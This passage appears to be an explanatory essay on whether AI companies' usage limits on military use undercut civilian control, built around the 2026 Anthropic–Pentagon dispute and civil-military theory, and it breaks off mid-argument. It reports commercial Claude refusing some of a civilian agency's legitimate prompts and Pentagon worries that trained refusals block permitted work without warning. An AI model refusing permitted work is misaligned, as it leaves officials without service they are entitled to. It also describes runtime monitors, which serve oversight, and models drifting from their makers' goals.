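# Do safety limits on AI models conflict with civilian control of the military?

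## The limits AI companies place on military use, and the 2026 dispute over them

Some companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) models to armed forces attach conditions to the sale. The most contested conditions forbid using a model for mass surveillance of a country's own citizens or in autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In 2026 these conditions led to an open break between the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, and the government declared the company a security risk and told its agencies to stop using the model. The dispute raises the general question of when such limits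 take authority away from the officials and commanders who lawfully hold it, and when they are a proper check on them.

Civilian control is the principle that elected officials and their appointees, not soldiers, decide on the use of armed force. It does not clearly apply to private suppliers, which are neither soldiers nor elected representatives.

Command authority is the lawful power to give military orders. In the United States, it runs from the president through the defense secretary to commanders. A limit on a tool affects that power when people who receive a lawful order cannot use the tool to carry it out, or can do so only by breaking a contract.

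President Donald Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to dictate to the armed forces. Anthropic answered that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, that it had only declined to supply its product for two purposes, and that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. A third view is that legislatures should set such limits, rather than Anthropic or the Pentagon.

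Which of these views is right depends partly on what kind of limits they were. Both were contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the Pentagon and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. Calling the limits "built into the model" is therefore only partly right, and understanding which part is right requires some knowledge of how companies restrict their models.

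### Three layers of limits

A vendor limit is any contractual or technical restriction a supplier places on how a customer may use its AI model. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of vendor limits.

The deepest layer is the trained refusal, a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. Before a customer receives Claude, Anthropic's large language model, the company trains it to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and this training produces the refusals. They occur when the model receives a request, even on a classified network that Anthropic cannot reach. Because a refusal comes from a tendency and not a rule, the model may decline something harmless or go along with something it should have declined. Anthropic gave the California court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed Claude model is static. To change its behavior, the company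 has to train a new model and the customer has to install it.

A runtime safeguard is software, separate from the model, that monitors the inputs and outputs of each request and may block them. Whoever runs the software controls it. Anthropic runs it on its own commercial service and can tighten or loosen it without changing the model. Its *Usage Policy* invites customers in certain fields, including cybersecurity and the life sciences, to apply for access with adjusted safeguards. But when Claude runs on military systems through a partner's platform, Anthropic can neither operate nor inspect any such software, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington.

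The usage policy, the outermost layer, is a set of contract terms that list what a customer may not do with a model. The company drafts it and the customer accepts it. The Pentagon used Claude through partners such as the data analytics firm Palantir, so the partners agreed to the policy. A usage policy doesn't block a prohibited request when someone makes it. It relies on people to keep their agreement, and they may face the ordinary consequences of breaking it. Changing the policy takes negotiation, though Anthropic's standard text gives the company more control over the outcome. A clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* allows Anthropic to adapt the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if Anthropic judges the remaining protections adequate. ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes companies' terms, objects that the public cannot find out which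 exceptions a government has obtained.

### Commercial Claude and Claude Gov

The Pentagon's main version of Claude was Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers only, which differed from the commercial product in every layer. Anthropic had partnered with Palantir and Amazon in November 2024 to bring Claude to intelligence and defense agencies. It announced Claude Gov on June 5, 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but the Pentagon had been using the models since March.

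| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusal | May decline to work with classified material | Declines less often when users work with classified material |
| Runtime safeguard | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for each prompt; cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | The general policy | Fewer restrictions: permits analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

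Anthropic said it had built these models using feedback from its government customers, and it advertised their lower rate of refusals as an improvement. A 2025 episode at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, shows why customers cared. The agency was using the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against the company, but the California court saw no sign in it of malice or even carelessness and noted that the agency had not been using Claude Gov. The episode is still a fair example of how a limit designed for the general public can get in the way of officials doing their job.

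The middle layer therefore restricted nothing in Claude Gov, which left only the contract and whatever tendencies the model had kept from its training. Claude Gov might still have declined an analyst's request to profile a city's population, but it would have done so because of a general disposition learned in training, not a mechanism for enforcing the contract. The Pentagon had a chance to find such dispositions before each new Claude model went into operational use, when it and outside cloud providers tested the model on prompts that imitated real tasks. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. Because tests only sample a model's behavior, they could not rule out unexpected refusals. One of the Pentagon's complaints, as a senior official told Axios for *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, was that Claude might block an application without warning.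 Deleting two prohibitions from the contract would not have resolved that complaint, because it concerns trained refusals.

### What the two disputed limits forbid

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the fullest public statement of the limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), where he called them limits on "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". The California court, describing the usage policy, referred to "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

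Amodei's surveillance limit allowed lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. It barred automatically assembling scattered data about Americans into a full picture of any person's life. He admitted that some of this is legal, writing that the government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. In his opinion, the law had not caught up with what AI can do with those records. The limit therefore forbids something the law may permit, so the company cannot defend it as a restatement of existing law. Anthropic also had a technical argument, which Amodei made in an email warning the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

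The weapons limit covered systems that choose and attack targets without any human involvement. It did not cover partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, which Amodei called vital to the defense of democracy. He allowed that fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defense, but objected that today's models are not reliable enough. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. His claim about reliability is supported by the undisputed facts in the California case, where the judge recorded that large language models can depart from their makers' goals and that the danger grows when they act with little or no supervision.

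Amodei thus gave mainly technical grounds for the weapons limit and mainly political ones for the surveillance limit. Makers of engines and explosives have long told customers that a product is unfit for some task, even when the customer thinks the warning too cautious. Calling a lawful practice incompatible with democracy is a policy judgment, and it is much less obvious that such a judgment belongs in a supplier's contract.

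Both limits were also vague. The senior official who spoke to Axios complained of a large gray area around them and said that the Pentagon could not work if it had to negotiate individual uses with a company. The inconsistent wording of the surveillance limit partly supports his complaint. "Domestic" surveillance and surveillance "of Americans" differ for a foreigner living in Ohio or an American living in Paris, and "mass" has no numerical threshold. A company can avoid this vagueness by tying its limit to the law, but the limit then forbids very little. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" in its usage policy, which may leave any legally authorized monitoring untouched.

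### From cooperation to exclusion

For more than a year the limits caused no visible trouble. American defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. While the restrictions were in force, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes and fine-tune them on Pentagon data. Anthropic's announcement of the award cited "strict usage policies" as one reason Claude was suitable for sensitive work. The Pentagon therefore had public notice of the policies, and Anthropic maintains that nobody there objected to them.

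That changed in the autumn of 2025 (in September, according to Anthropic), when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million civilian and military staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, began trading emails and draft contract language on December 4. In a message of January 15, 2026, Amodei wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations.

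By then Hegseth had extended the demand to all the Pentagon's AI suppliers. In an AI strategy issued on January 9, he required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. The use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that governs force in general, not a higher one specific to AI (Defense One, 2026).

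In his memorandum, Hegseth also barred models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and he ordered benchmarks of objectivity within 90 days. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He told his staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of models behaving in ways people don't intend. This is close to the opposite of Amodei's position on weapons. The two men could agree that the models make mistakes and still disagree about how much error is tolerable and who should decide.

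Axios reported in February that the Pentagon was asking four leading laboratories, including Anthropic, to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". For their unclassified Pentagon work, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. According to the senior official, one of these three had accepted the new standard in full and the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. The official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be hard, because the other companies' models were behind in specialized government uses.

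Relations had soured further over the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, in which the military used Claude through Palantir. The official said that an Anthropic executive had asked a counterpart at Palantir whether Claude had been used, in a way that suggested the executive disapproved because people had been shot. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company had discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters. The California court later considered what seems to be the same episode. It found it undisputed that, before the government acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. It is still unclear what the executive asked and why.

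On February 24 Amodei and colleagues met Hegseth in Washington. The government has not contested the account that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised them. He then set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on February 27 for Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and he attached two threats to it:

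- Exclusion: the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds.
- Compulsion: the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, and make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

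Amodei publicly refused on February 26, in the statement that set out the two limits. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, and that it would help if the Pentagon wanted to switch suppliers. He called the threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as indispensable. The two are hard to reconcile, though a military that depends on a tool has some reason to worry about a supplier that reserves the right to restrict it.

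At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said no contractor, supplier or partner of the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic, but he required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Within hours, the Pentagon and OpenAI announced an agreement.

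The formal designation, dated March 3, rested on a four-page risk memorandum by Michael. Anthropic received the designation the next day, and it was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as applying only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts, not to their other dealings with the company. Hegseth had invoked two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 supply chain law, can start a process that ends in exclusion from the whole federal government.

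Even then the two sides kept talking. On March 4 Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. In April, with the designation still in place, Amodei discussed collaboration on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, with senior White House officials, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

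### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It did not ask either court to make the Pentagon buy its product.

In California, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26 and final judgment on most of its claims on August 27. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judgment struck down the designation under the first statute and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

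The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued, and on September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

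## What civilian control means to Huntington, Janowitz and later scholars

The courts are deciding whether the government acted lawfully when it excluded Anthropic. Hegseth's charge that the company wanted a veto over military operations raises the question of what civilian control requires and of whom, which no statute answers. Scholars have argued about this since the 1950s. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2025) writes in *Right or Wrong?* that the central problem is how to have an armed force strong enough to protect a society from its enemies, yet obedient enough not to threaten that society.

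Most American work on civilian control goes back to two books, *The Soldier and the State* (1957) by the political scientist Samuel Huntington and *The Professional Soldier* (1960) by the sociologist Morris Janowitz. The two men disagree about whether military work can be separate from politics, and their disagreement is directly relevant to who may restrict a weapon or an AI model.

### Huntington: autonomy in return for obedience

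Huntington started from two pressures that shape every armed force, the need to meet threats to its society's security and the need to fit that society's dominant ideas and institutions. He thought the two conflicted sharply in the United States of the 1950s. Atkinson (2023) explains in *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals* that Huntington held that soldiers must be pessimistic about human nature, put the group before the individual and defer to authority. American civilians tended to do the opposite on all three counts.

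Before the Cold War, Americans had maintained civilian control by keeping their army small between wars and dividing authority over it between the president and Congress. The Soviet threat ruled out a small army, and Huntington had little faith in divided authority. He had already argued in *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (1956) that the Constitution now obstructed civilian control. Officers who answer to both the president and Congress can play one off against the other, which draws them into politics.

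Huntington's solution was to turn officers into professionals. He defined a profession by its expertise, responsibility and corporateness. An officer's expertise is the "management of violence", which means planning and directing armed force rather than firing weapons, and it takes years of study. Responsibility means that officers serve society as their client and use this skill only for purposes society approves, as a surgeon operates only for the patient's benefit. Corporateness is the officers' sense of forming one body, distinct from laymen, with its own schools, ranks and rules of admission.

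Civilians can try to secure obedience in two ways. Under subjective control, they make the military share the interests and values of a civilian group. Huntington objected that civilians are divided into competing parties, classes and branches of government, so subjective control means control by whichever group is ahead, and the groups compete for control of the army. Under objective control, civilians give a professional, politically neutral officer corps autonomy in military matters. Huntington described this as "militarizing the military, making them the tool of the state".

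Huntington argues, roughly, that officers become more obedient when civilians leave them to run military affairs. He reasons that officers who have their own sphere put their ambition into mastering it. Their standing then depends on what other officers think of their military skill, so political activity gains them little and loses them respect. Having no political program, they have no reason to prefer one government to another, and such a corps "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" that holds legitimate authority. These officers are also better at fighting, so the state gains security as well as obedience. Classics of Strategy's *The Soldier and the State* calls the arrangement a bargain. Civilians who meddle in military affairs break their side of it and weaken the professionalism that their control depends on.

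Huntington limited officers' autonomy to operations and tactics and left policy and grand strategy to civilians. A commander who finds that a military decision has political consequences should let political leaders make it. But Huntington thought professional standards justify disobeying a statesman's order if it is "militarily absurd" and has no political side at all. This right to refuse rests on the officer's competence, so it does not extend to matters of policy.

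### What the separation costs

Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, attacked the line between the two spheres in *Supreme Command* (2002). He called Huntington's account the "normal theory" of civil-military relations and contrasted it with the conduct of four wartime leaders, Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. All four questioned their generals closely about matters that Huntington would have left to the generals, and Cohen thought they won partly for that reason. He recommended an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the civilian has the last word. Civilians need to examine military details because a choice of target or weapon can alienate an ally or widen a war. On Cohen's view, asking how often an AI model misidentifies targets is part of a defense secretary's job.

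Experts also disagree, so it is impossible simply to defer to them. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, point out that in 2006 some of President George W. Bush's distinguished military advisers favored sending more troops to Iraq and others opposed it. Somebody had to choose between them, because the disagreement could not be settled by military expertise.

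The political scientist Risa Brooks examined how Huntington's ideas have affected the officers who grew up with them in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020). She argues that officers who consider themselves apolitical by definition may not notice when their actions have political effects. Resigning in protest is one such action, since it makes a decision more politically damaging for the president. In surveys from the late 1990s, 28 percent of veterans who had served at high levels thought resignation was an appropriate response to an "unwise" order. By 2013 the figure was 63 percent, and 23 percent thought an officer should resist carrying out the order, even at the risk of a court-martial.

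She also separates civilian authority from civilian control. Soldiers may obey every order while civilians have little idea what the armed forces are doing or whether it serves civilian aims. In her view, Huntington's norms encourage this because they lead officers to treat oversight as an intrusion and give civilians an excuse to neglect it. Her main example is Trump's first term, when he gave commanders more freedom to order raids and air strikes and said he was letting the military do its job. Meanwhile, the American command in Afghanistan classified data on the performance of Afghan security forces, and in April 2019 it decided to stop its regular district-by-district assessments of how much of the population the Taliban controlled.

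The third cost she identifies is strategic. Officers trained to keep politics out of their analysis may win battles that serve no purpose. During Barack Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal pressed for a controversial increase in troops. Ten years later he said that perhaps he should have made do with fewer, but that as a "technician" he had needed the increase to meet his operational objectives. General Martin Dempsey described a related mismatch, in which officers expect a clear objective before they draw up options, while elected officials want to see the options before they settle on an objective.

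Risa Brooks describes these habits more convincingly than she traces them to Huntington. Officers who would resist an unwise order are breaking his rules, so the surveys are mainly evidence that his norms fail to restrain many officers. She acknowledges that Trump may have delegated so much partly to win favor with the troops. *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) goes further and links his influence to America's failures in long counterinsurgencies, though those failures had many other causes. The underlying objection still stands, because war serves political ends and officials cannot always tell in advance which military details will matter politically.

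Atkinson objects on moral grounds that officers who carry out the wishes of any legitimate government sound too much like the defendants at Nuremberg. He argues that professionals owe it to their clients not to use their knowledge for their own ends, but also have a duty to keep clients from abusing that knowledge. A company that won't let a government use its model for mass surveillance is making a similar claim. But Atkinson was writing about officers, who swear an oath to the Constitution and answer to military law.

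The Ashbrook Center (2007) judged that Huntington's best insights, on military subordination and professionalism, do not depend on the problematic parts of his model.

### Janowitz: control through shared public values

Janowitz thought nuclear weapons had made the separation of spheres unworkable. If a border clash can escalate to nuclear war, how a colonel handles it is a political matter. Janowitz therefore wanted the armed forces to become a "constabulary force" that would always be ready to act, use as little force as possible, and aim for stable international relations instead of victory. The name comes from policing. Like police officers, soldiers in such a force would have to consider how each use of force affects the peace they are supposed to keep. The Trebuchet's *Panel Remarks* contrasts Huntington, who argued for separating the military from politics and society, with Janowitz,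 who argued for integrating it.

Officers who do political work need to understand politics, and Janowitz accepted that they would have some part in it, though he still wanted them to stay out of party politics. He relied on officers' education and what he called "military honor" instead of Huntington's blanket ban. Rosa Brooks (2025), a law professor and former Pentagon official (not the scholar Risa Brooks), adds in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* that he favored decisions made jointly by civilians and soldiers. Janowitz feared that a military cut off from society would develop needs of its own and lose sight of the public's. In his view, officers obey in large part because they remain members of the society they serve and hold its values.

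To a follower of Huntington, this looks like subjective control under another name. But Janowitz wanted soldiers to share the values of the public as a whole, not those of a party or class. That answers the objection only if the public has common values about the use of force, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. *No Right to Be Wrong* (2021), a study of American opinion by Ronald Krebs, Robert Ralston and Aaron Rapport, found that views of civilian control depended on who was president. In June 2019, with Trump in office, Republicans were less deferential to the military than Democrats were, although conservatives might be expected to defer to it more. Democrats wanted the military to act as a check on a president they abhorred.

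The social ties that Janowitz counted on have also weakened since the United States ended the draft. Rosa Brooks reports that 18 percent of American adults were veterans in 1980 and only 6 percent are now. Half of active-duty troops live in six Southern states. The force has more women and people of color than it once did, so it has not become less representative in every respect. But military service increasingly runs in families, and recent research suggests that soldiers' respect for their civilian leaders is falling.

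Janowitz's theory has another weakness, which it shares with Huntington's. Both rely on what officers believe, and neither explains very well why officers would obey an order that they think is mistaken and think they could get away with ignoring.

### Feaver: monitoring, punishment and the right to be wrong

Feaver, who had earlier studied the command of nuclear weapons, noticed that American civilians had not behaved during the Cold War as Huntington said they must. According to the summary of his argument in the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, they interfered constantly, yet the United States prevailed without losing control of its armed forces. To explain this, Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, replaced the theory of professional restraint with one borrowed from economics. Civilian leaders are the principal, who delegates a task, and the military is the agent, who carries it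 out and may have different aims.

An agent is "working" when it does what the principal wants and "shirking" when it pursues its own preferences. Even a hardworking general is shirking in this sense if he delays an order he dislikes, inflates the estimated cost of an operation or leaks a plan to the press. Civilians can detect shirking by monitoring the military through inspections, audits and required reports. Monitoring takes time and money and uses up goodwill, and the more it takes, the less intrusively civilians are likely to monitor. When they catch someone shirking, they have to decide whether to punish it.

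A simplified version of the officer's calculation shows how the parts fit together. Let *b* be what the officer gains by shirking, *d* the chance that civilians detect it, *p* the chance that they punish it once detected, and *c* what the punishment would cost the officer. Shirking pays when

*b* > *d* × *p* × *c*.

If civilians detect half of all shirking and punish a fifth of what they detect, an officer who shirks has a one-in-ten chance of punishment. The officer then has reason to shirk whenever the gain, *b*, is more than a tenth of the harm the punishment would do. Civilians can deter shirking by watching more closely or punishing more often. They can also hope that officers share their goals, which lowers *b*, and the professional norms that Huntington and Janowitz describe still matter for this reason.

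Detecting insubordination is of little use if civilians don't punish it. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compared two cases in which they say there is little doubt that insubordination occurred. Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur after MacArthur defied him during the Korean War, but Bill Clinton kept General Colin Powell on after Powell scuttled Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

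The model explains when officers will obey but doesn't by itself explain why they should, particularly when they know more about war than the civilians giving the orders. Feaver answers that civilians have a right to be wrong. Feaver and Kohn base this right on a chain of delegation, not on superior wisdom. Voters choose officials and can remove them, and those officials direct the military under the Constitution and the law. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes the same principle in words that would also apply to engineers: "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge."

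Expertise therefore entitles officers to be heard but not to decide. They should present unwelcome options. They should not hide options they dislike, or offer a single plan labeled "best military advice" so that rejecting it looks reckless. Feaver and Kohn say that civilian leaders also decide where to draw the line between civilian and military matters, and may move it when technology changes.

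The right covers foolish orders but not illegal ones, which the American system handles under separate rules. It is also less popular than one might expect in a democracy. In a 2013 survey that Risa Brooks cites, 83 percent of civilians thought a president should basically follow the generals' advice in wartime.

Alice Hunt Friend notes in *Mightier Than the Sword* that the American founders worried mainly about controlling the civilians who commanded the army. With George III and Oliver Cromwell in mind, they took care that no single civilian could amass too much power. The right to be wrong therefore belongs to a government whose parts check one another, not to the defense secretary alone. Congress and the courts can overrule him without any loss of civilian control, but it is much less clear that a company can.

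### Where a supplier fits

All these theories concern officials and officers, so a supplier has no obvious place in them. Civilian control has never meant control by just any civilian. Feaver and Kohn note that even within the government, only the president and the defense secretary may properly give the military an order. The usual definition of a civilian, which Rosa Brooks sets out and then criticizes, is much broader. It covers anyone who is not a member of the uniformed services, including a software executive.

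A supplier cannot simply claim the autonomy Huntington gave to officers, because it does not meet all of his marks of a profession. An AI company has expertise, and it probably knows better than any general how its model fails. But it answers to its owners and other customers as well as to the state, and it does not belong to a body of people under military discipline. It has not agreed to obey in exchange for autonomy, so officials also cannot demand from it the obedience that an officer owes them.

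Feaver's model fits somewhat better, since governments often delegate work to contractors. A contractor becomes an agent for the tasks it has agreed to do. If it openly declines another task before signing, it isn't shirking, because nobody has delegated that task to it. Trained refusals are harder to fit into the model. An AI model may unexpectedly decline part of a job that the contract allows. Nobody at the company has decided to disobey, but the commander is in much the same position as one whose subordinate has quietly failed to carry out an order.

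The closest scholarship on private suppliers is about companies that provide guards, trainers and fighters. In *The Market for Force* (2005), the political scientist Deborah Avant distinguished three kinds of control. Functional control concerns what a force can do, political control concerns who decides on its use, and social control concerns how well its use fits wider values such as democracy and human rights. Hiring a company can strengthen one kind and weaken another. Avant found that in the United States, hiring companies has tended to favor the president over Congress and to make the use of force less visible to the public.

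Rosa Brooks reaches a similar conclusion about the years since the September 11 attacks. Contractors working for the Pentagon let the military do more than it otherwise could. Those working for the CIA or the State Department, outside military command, can reduce the military's power. Either way, using contractors often helps the executive branch avoid the checks that Congress and the courts would apply to soldiers.

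Both scholars worry mostly about contractors who do too much for the executive, whereas Hegseth complained that a contractor would do too little. This difference partly favors Anthropic, because a supplier that declines a task cannot help a president carry it out beyond the view of Congress. But the refusal doesn't restore any of the power Congress has lost, and it leaves a private company with a say that voters never granted.

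Rosa Brooks thinks the problem is more fundamental than contracting. Scholars focused on officers because the military once had a near-monopoly on the means of mass coercion, and in her view it no longer does. She points to cyberattacks, AI-generated disinformation and Elon Musk, whose Starlink satellites provide communications that the American military depends on. Defining "the military" as only the uniformed services leaves these powers out of the study of civil-military relations, while defining it as everyone capable of using force on a large scale makes the words "military" and "civilian" meaningless. She also observes that Trump's dismissals of senior officers in 2025 left civilians firmly in control of the military, but that such control doesn't guarantee democracy or human rights. Brooks makes a good case that private power over military tools matters, but she calls for new ways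 of analyzing that power without offering any.

### Three tests for a vendor limit

The older theories can still supply standards if adapted to a third party. The tests below are inferences from the work of Huntington, Janowitz and Feaver, who did not devise them.

Huntington's test is whether a limit puts an outsider between the officials who give an order and the officers who carry it out. A limit that requires the supplier to approve individual operations clearly does. A fixed limit that the military knew about when it bought the product is more like the range of a missile, which commanders plan around without consulting the manufacturer. A contractual ban on something the product can do falls between these cases, since only the contract stops an officer from using it that way. If officers ask for a limit because they find a model unreliable, no outsider is involved.

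**Janowitz's test** is whether a limit ties force to public values and is itself answerable to the public. A company's limit may meet only one of these conditions. For example, most Americans might share the company's dislike of mass surveillance, but they cannot vote out its directors. Laws and court rulings are stronger evidence of public values than a company's own principles, and a published limit is easier to challenge than a secret one. Private exceptions for government customers therefore count against a usage policy, even if each one is sensible.

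**Feaver's test** is whether officials can see a limit, weigh it and remove it. They can read a usage policy, but they may discover a trained refusal only when the model refuses. To weigh a limit, they need to know the reasons for it and its drawbacks, including how often the model errs without it. They can remove it by renegotiating the contract, having the model retrained or changing suppliers. Changing suppliers helps little in the middle of a war if it takes a year. "Officials" must include legislators, because a defense secretary cannot remove a limit that Congress has written into law. Congress can repeal it, and voters can replace members who refuse to repeal it.

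## The view that suppliers must not limit lawful commands

The Pentagon holds that a company selling to the armed forces may not restrict any lawful use of its product. Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that he wouldn't let a company dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Three days later he demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose", in a post quoted in McBeth's *Anthropic & the Fight to Avoid AI Abuse* (2026). Michael promised that the Pentagon would always obey the law but not the "whims of any one for-profit tech company", according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to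 the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Trump and Hegseth also accused Anthropic of endangering American lives, according to Reuters.

These officials claimed only the right to choose among lawful options without a supplier's consent. Several commentators accept that principle but dislike what the government did in its name. Four arguments support the principle, and some are stronger than others.

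### Voters do not elect executives

1. In a democracy, people whom voters can remove should decide how the country uses armed force.
2. A supplier that limits what a military tool may do is making part of that decision.
3. Voters cannot remove a supplier's executives.
4. Therefore, suppliers should not set such limits.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson made this argument in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, writing that Amodei is neither elected nor accountable to the public, whereas the Pentagon answers to an elected president. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, argued in The Washington Times (2026) that officials, not contractors, bear the moral and political responsibility for using force. Thompson also quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who points out that even a limit that sounds simple requires somebody to decide what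 "autonomous" and "defensive" mean, for instance when a system protects an asset during an offensive. Luckey doesn't want executives to make that decision. The argument rests on what Feaver calls officials' right to be wrong, so it doesn't require them to be wise.

The second premise is the weak point. A company that won't supply a tool for some task is deciding only what its own product will do. The president can still order the task, and the armed forces can use other means. In remarks to investors in March, published in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei said, "We don't see ourselves as having an operational role."

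Elected officials also disagreed with one another. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Hegseth on February 27 that the threats against Anthropic were "a chilling abuse of government power" (Office of Senator Markey (2026)). One senator cannot overrule the Pentagon, but voters elect Congress as well as the president, so an appeal to elections doesn't by itself favor the contract terms that an appointed secretary prefers. Thompson also conceded, recalling Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency, that one might have hoped for telephone companies to take a stand like Anthropic's. If so, refusals by unelected executives are sometimes welcome, and anyone making the argument has to explain when.

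### Lawful use is for the government to judge

1. Congress decides by law what the armed forces may do.
2. The executive branch applies those laws, and Congress and the courts can correct it.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use puts its own judgment in place of theirs.
4. Therefore, contracts should allow every lawful use.

Thompson asks in Stratechery what the standard for permitted uses could be, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. The question is hard to answer for Anthropic's surveillance limit, because Amodei admitted that some of what the limit forbids is legal. The D.C. Circuit was similarly reluctant to second-guess the executive when it refused to suspend the designation in April. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war, as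 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records.

But the third premise wrongly equates permission with obligation. A law that lets an agency buy location data does not oblige anyone to sell it. If Congress has permitted a practice without requiring companies to assist, a company that declines has not overruled Congress.

An "any lawful use" clause also lets the executive branch's own lawyers decide, at least at first, what is lawful. Thompson acknowledges that the National Security Agency can be "aggressive and creative" in its interpretations. The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that the clause permits more as AI makes more things feasible under laws written before AI existed. Judge Lin declined to decide how far "all lawful uses" extends. The Cato Institute agreed with her that the matter was not for the court, and added that it belongs to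 Congress.

Thompson answers that legislators should close such gaps, and that an executive who closes them privately sets a precedent worse than the gap itself. He may be right about the precedent. But until legislators act, either the buyer's or the seller's default terms will apply, and the lawfulness of a use doesn't determine whose terms those should be.

### A patchwork of private restrictions

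1. The Pentagon buys from many suppliers and combines their products in its operations.
2. If one supplier may attach moral restrictions, all may, and their restrictions will differ.
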